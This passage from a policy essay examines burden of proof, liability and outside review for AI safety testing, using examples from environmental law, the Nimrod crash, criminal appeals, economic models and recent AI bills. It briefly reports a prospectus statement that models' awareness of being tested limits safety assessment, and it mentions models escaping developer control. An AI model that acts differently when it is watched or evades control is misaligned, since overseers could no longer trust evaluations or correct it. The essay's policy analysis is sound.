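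Strict enforcement may also have had benefits that page counts don't measure. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that agencies often changed a project to reduce its damage and so avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. An AI developer could similarly limit a release to avoid a demanding review, which might make the public safer even though nobody ran the tests.

A long defensive document can also be candid. US securities law makes a company liable for important omissions from the documents it files before selling shares. Investors generally don't have to prove that an omission caused their loss, and the company can reduce the damages by proving that something else did. Anthropic's prospectus used roughly 80 of its 261 main pages for risks, according to Wang and Soni, while SpaceX's used about 38 of 277. Anthropic's prospectus said that models' awareness of tests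 is "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety. The lawyers' fear of leaving something out probably helped get that statement published.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for many years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. Preparing it was the best chance to notice the danger before the accident.

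In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of paperwork.

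The Nimrod safety case suggests that making the developer show that a system is safe may not make it look for danger. The ministry asked for a document, but nobody on the receiving side was ready to reject it, so the company could meet its burden without finding the problem. Kierans and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where researchers described a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance.

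Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter, in plain language, and written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of defending a conclusion.

### Flawed criminal trials

US criminal courts have for decades applied the "reasonable probability" test from *Strickland* to claims that a defence lawyer was incompetent and to claims that the prosecution withheld evidence favourable to the defendant.

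Defendants who prove that prosecutors withheld evidence usually still lose. In a 2014 study for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Veritas Initiative, Kathleen Ridolfi and colleagues examined 620 federal court decisions about withheld evidence. Prosecutors had disclosed favourable information late or not at all in 145 of them, and won 86 per cent of those cases, usually because judges did not think the information would have mattered. The sponsors represent or sympathise with defendants, but the study used published rulings that others can check.

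That figure might mean that most withheld evidence is unimportant. DNA testing offers a better check because it has shown that some convicted people were innocent. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 such people in 2008 and found written appeal rulings for 133. Courts had reversed only 14 per cent of those convictions before the DNA results, about the same rate as for similar prisoners without DNA evidence. In about half of the 133 cases, judges had commented that the person was probably guilty. The Innocence Project, which represents such prisoners, found in 2010 that when people later cleared by DNA had complained of incompetent lawyers, courts had rejected 81 per cent of the complaints.

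These samples leave out innocent people whose early appeals succeeded and who never needed a DNA test, so they make judges look less accurate than they are. Still, they show how predicting a verdict can go wrong, because judges relied on remaining evidence that the flaw itself had made look stronger. A judge who asks whether a developer would have released a model anyway may make the same mistake by relying on the developer's other good test results.

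None of these studies measured whether lawyers or prosecutors took less care because of the test. William Landes and Richard Posner came closer in 2001 with an economic study of more than 1,000 federal criminal appeals. They found that appellate judges were more likely to reverse a conviction if the prosecutor's or trial judge's error was deliberate. That suggests appellate judges apply the outcome test flexibly to preserve deterrence where they think it matters most.

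Some states also require prosecutors to open most of their files to the defense, whether or not the evidence would affect the outcome of the case. A 2017 study by Ben Grunwald of these laws in North Carolina and Texas found no reliable evidence that they changed case results. He measured results such as guilty pleas, so his study doesn't show whether prosecutors became more careful.

### When a test creates evidence against the tester

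A company can also respond to the burden of proof by testing less. Suppose the law has an outcome test and a $1 million fine, with a 50 per cent chance of discovery. A company that skips a test has an expected penalty of $50,000, because a challenger would have only a one-in-ten chance of proving what the test would have found. If the company runs the test, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway, the challenger's chance might be nine in ten, which raises the expected penalty to $450,000. This difference gives a company a reason to skip the test only if it would release the model despite a bad result.

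Fining a company for skipping a test removes the advantage of not looking for problems, but only if the company was required to run that test. Under SB 53, a developer largely decides which tests it must run when it writes its framework, so it can respond to the fines by committing to less.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed a similar problem with product risks in 2012. In their model, a law that makes companies disclose what they learn about risks may lead them to learn less, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. The same is true if companies are liable only for negligence. The disclosure law has no such effect if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careful, because hiding a risk then saves them no money. Polinsky and Shavell assume that companies estimate their expected costs correctly, which they may not do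 for risks that nobody understands.

Meta may have restricted its virtual reality research because earlier studies had been used against it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies that became evidence against the company. According to *The Washington Post*, four current and former employees told Congress in 2025 that Meta had then changed its rules for sensitive research. They said that its lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked studies of children using its headsets, and that researchers were advised to write their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. Both accounts could be true, since a company can approve many studies and still avoid the most dangerous questions.

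Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records protect a developer by letting it show a court that it took reasonable care. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation of governance could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is plausible for a company whose records show careful work, but if staff warned against a release, the records would help the other side. A company often has to decide what to write down before it knows whether the records will help or hurt it.

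### Economic models of the burden

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (1997) asked who should have the burden if the aim is to settle disputes cheaply. In their basic model, both sides can pay for decisive evidence, but neither does so to support a claim it knows is false. Suppose one in ten challenged reviews is seriously flawed, a challenger has to spend $5 million to prove a flaw, and a developer can prove that a review was sound for $200,000. If the challenger has the burden, one dispute in ten costs $5 million, an average of $500,000. If the developer has it, nine disputes in ten cost $200,000, an average of $180,000, so the developer should have the burden. If only one review in a hundred were flawed, the averages would be $50,000 and $198,000, and the challenger should have it.

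Cheap access to its own logs isn't enough to justify putting the burden of proof on the developer, because the frequency of flaws matters too. The model also assumes that decisive evidence exists, but if nobody ran the relevant test, spending money may not produce any.

Louis Kaplow (2012) argued that the standard of proof should depend on how much harmful conduct it deters and how much useful conduct it discourages, and that "more likely than not" isn't inherently the right standard. Suppose that under a low standard, courts would fine 60 per cent of careless developers and, by mistake, 20 per cent of careful ones. Under a higher standard, they would fine 30 per cent and 2 per cent. If the fine is $1 million, being careful saves a developer $400,000 in expected fines under the low standard and $280,000 under the high one. The low standard gives developers more reason to be careful, but it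 also raises a careful developer's expected fines from $20,000 to $200,000, which may discourage it from testing openly or releasing useful models.

Kaplow's approach assumes that companies know roughly how courts behave and respond accordingly. It also requires estimates of how often courts make mistakes, which nobody has for AI reviews because no penalty case has reached a verdict.

Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani (2019) modelled a company that pays for research to persuade a regulator to approve a product. If the regulator cannot commit to a high standard in advance, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. If the regulator can commit, it gets more research, unless the standard is so high that the company gives up on the product. When research is expensive enough, it is best for society to let the company decide. In the main version of the model,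 both sides see the results as they arrive. AI developers can run tests privately and choose which to publish, so leaving the decision to them is riskier than the model suggests.

A weak rule can also be worse than none, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a developer that builds a general model and a business that adapts it for customers. Each adds safety at its own expense, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Suppose each point of safety earns $4 million, which they split equally, and adding x points costs a company x² million dollars. With no rule, each adds one point and makes a $3 million profit, so the product has two points of safety.

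If a regulator requires the business to deliver at least 1.8 points of safety, the developer can stop spending on safety because the business must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to $3.6 million, the business's falls to $0.36 million, and the product is less safe than before the rule. If the regulator instead requires 1.2 points from the developer and 2.4 points in the finished product, each earns $3.36 million and the product is safer.

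Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone complies, so the burden of proof plays no part in their model. Their result is still indirectly relevant, because outside reviewers could affect a developer in the same way as the regulated business does. If a reviewer's certificate were enough to satisfy the law, the developer might cut its own checks and rely on the reviewer to find problems.

### Fining the flaw, but scaling the fine

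A law can penalize a flaw whether or not it changed the decision. If the penalty depends on how serious the flaw was, as it does under SB 53, the flaw's likely effect on the release still influences how much the company pays, but uncertainty about that effect no longer lets the company escape a penalty.

Better detection would reduce the need for large fines. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the records and staff access it needs. It would also exempt reasonable, good-faith statements in a company's reports, which should make candour less risky. If audits raised the chance of discovery from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected fine for a violation carrying a $1 million penalty would rise from $500,000 to $900,000, still far below the cost of a week's delay.

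### Shifting the burden when records are missing

US employment law has a rule for missing records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed pay for time their employer had not properly recorded. The Supreme Court ruled that if an employer fails to keep the records the law requires, workers need only give enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of their hours. The employer must then prove the exact hours or show that the estimate is wrong.

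A similar rule for AI could leave the burden with a challenger as long as the developer had kept proper records of a required test. If the records were missing, the developer would have to show that its decision would have been the same. Developers would then gain nothing by keeping fewer records. One reason for such a rule is that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to evaluation results, according to the findings in a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

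The rule would not help if a developer kept excellent records of a weak test. It might also lead companies to save everything and bury the important material, as agencies are accused of doing in environmental studies. A short list of required records would limit this. It could include the version of the model tested, the tools, the raw scores, and who approved the release and why.

### Protecting developers who pass outside review

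Several proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits if they meet some standard. This gives developers more reason to be careful if careful developers are more likely than careless ones to meet the standard. Suppose a developer without protection expects to pay $10 million in damages, and passing an outside review grants protection. If careful developers pass 95 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent, being careful saves $4.5 million in expected damages. If careless developers also pass 95 per cent of the time, being careful saves nothing.

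Some of the proposed standards would be very easy to meet. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published safety protocols and reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would also have let developers satisfy the requirements just by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules. PPC Land quotes Elena Gurevich, a lawyer who works on AI, as warning that such a law would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has largely the same core requirements as the laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

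The federal RISE Act of 2025 would give developers conditional immunity for some errors made by AI that professionals use, such as a doctor's diagnostic software. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a developer has to publish a description of its tests at least as rigorous as those of its "industry peers". If every developer tests badly, they can all meet that standard. In an ordinary negligence case, a court could still find the whole industry careless, as judges once did with tugboats that had no radios.

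*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a stricter proposal from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Government would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them each year. Certified developers could not be sued over customers' misuse of their models unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable if a model escaped from their control. For very large harms, Ball suggests the law could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let the victim disprove it.

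Officials might be reluctant to revoke a body's licence, because every developer it had certified would lose protection too. The proposal would also require each body to deposit money that it could lose, and developers to carry insurance, so that insurers had a reason to examine the tests. California's SB 813, a similar bill, stalled in 2025, and its supporters planned a new version for 2026, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

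By June 2026 OpenAI was arguing that federal law should not offer "blanket safe harbors", meaning complete protection for anyone who complies. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's plan leaves open the central question of whether compliance would protect a developer or only count as evidence that it had been careful. If compliance were only evidence, a jury could still ask whether the review had been any good.

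The FRONTIER Act protects the reviewer instead. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, and people injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, after proving wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. But a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and that the developer had ignored it. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to find problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable one, which could produce the same long, defensive reports as environmental law.

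Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would avoid disputes about the review by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that anyone had tested it badly. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, developers under this law would also have no reason to avoid learning about risks. But a company can pay only up to the value of its assets and insurance, so liability beyond that gives it no more incentive to be careful.
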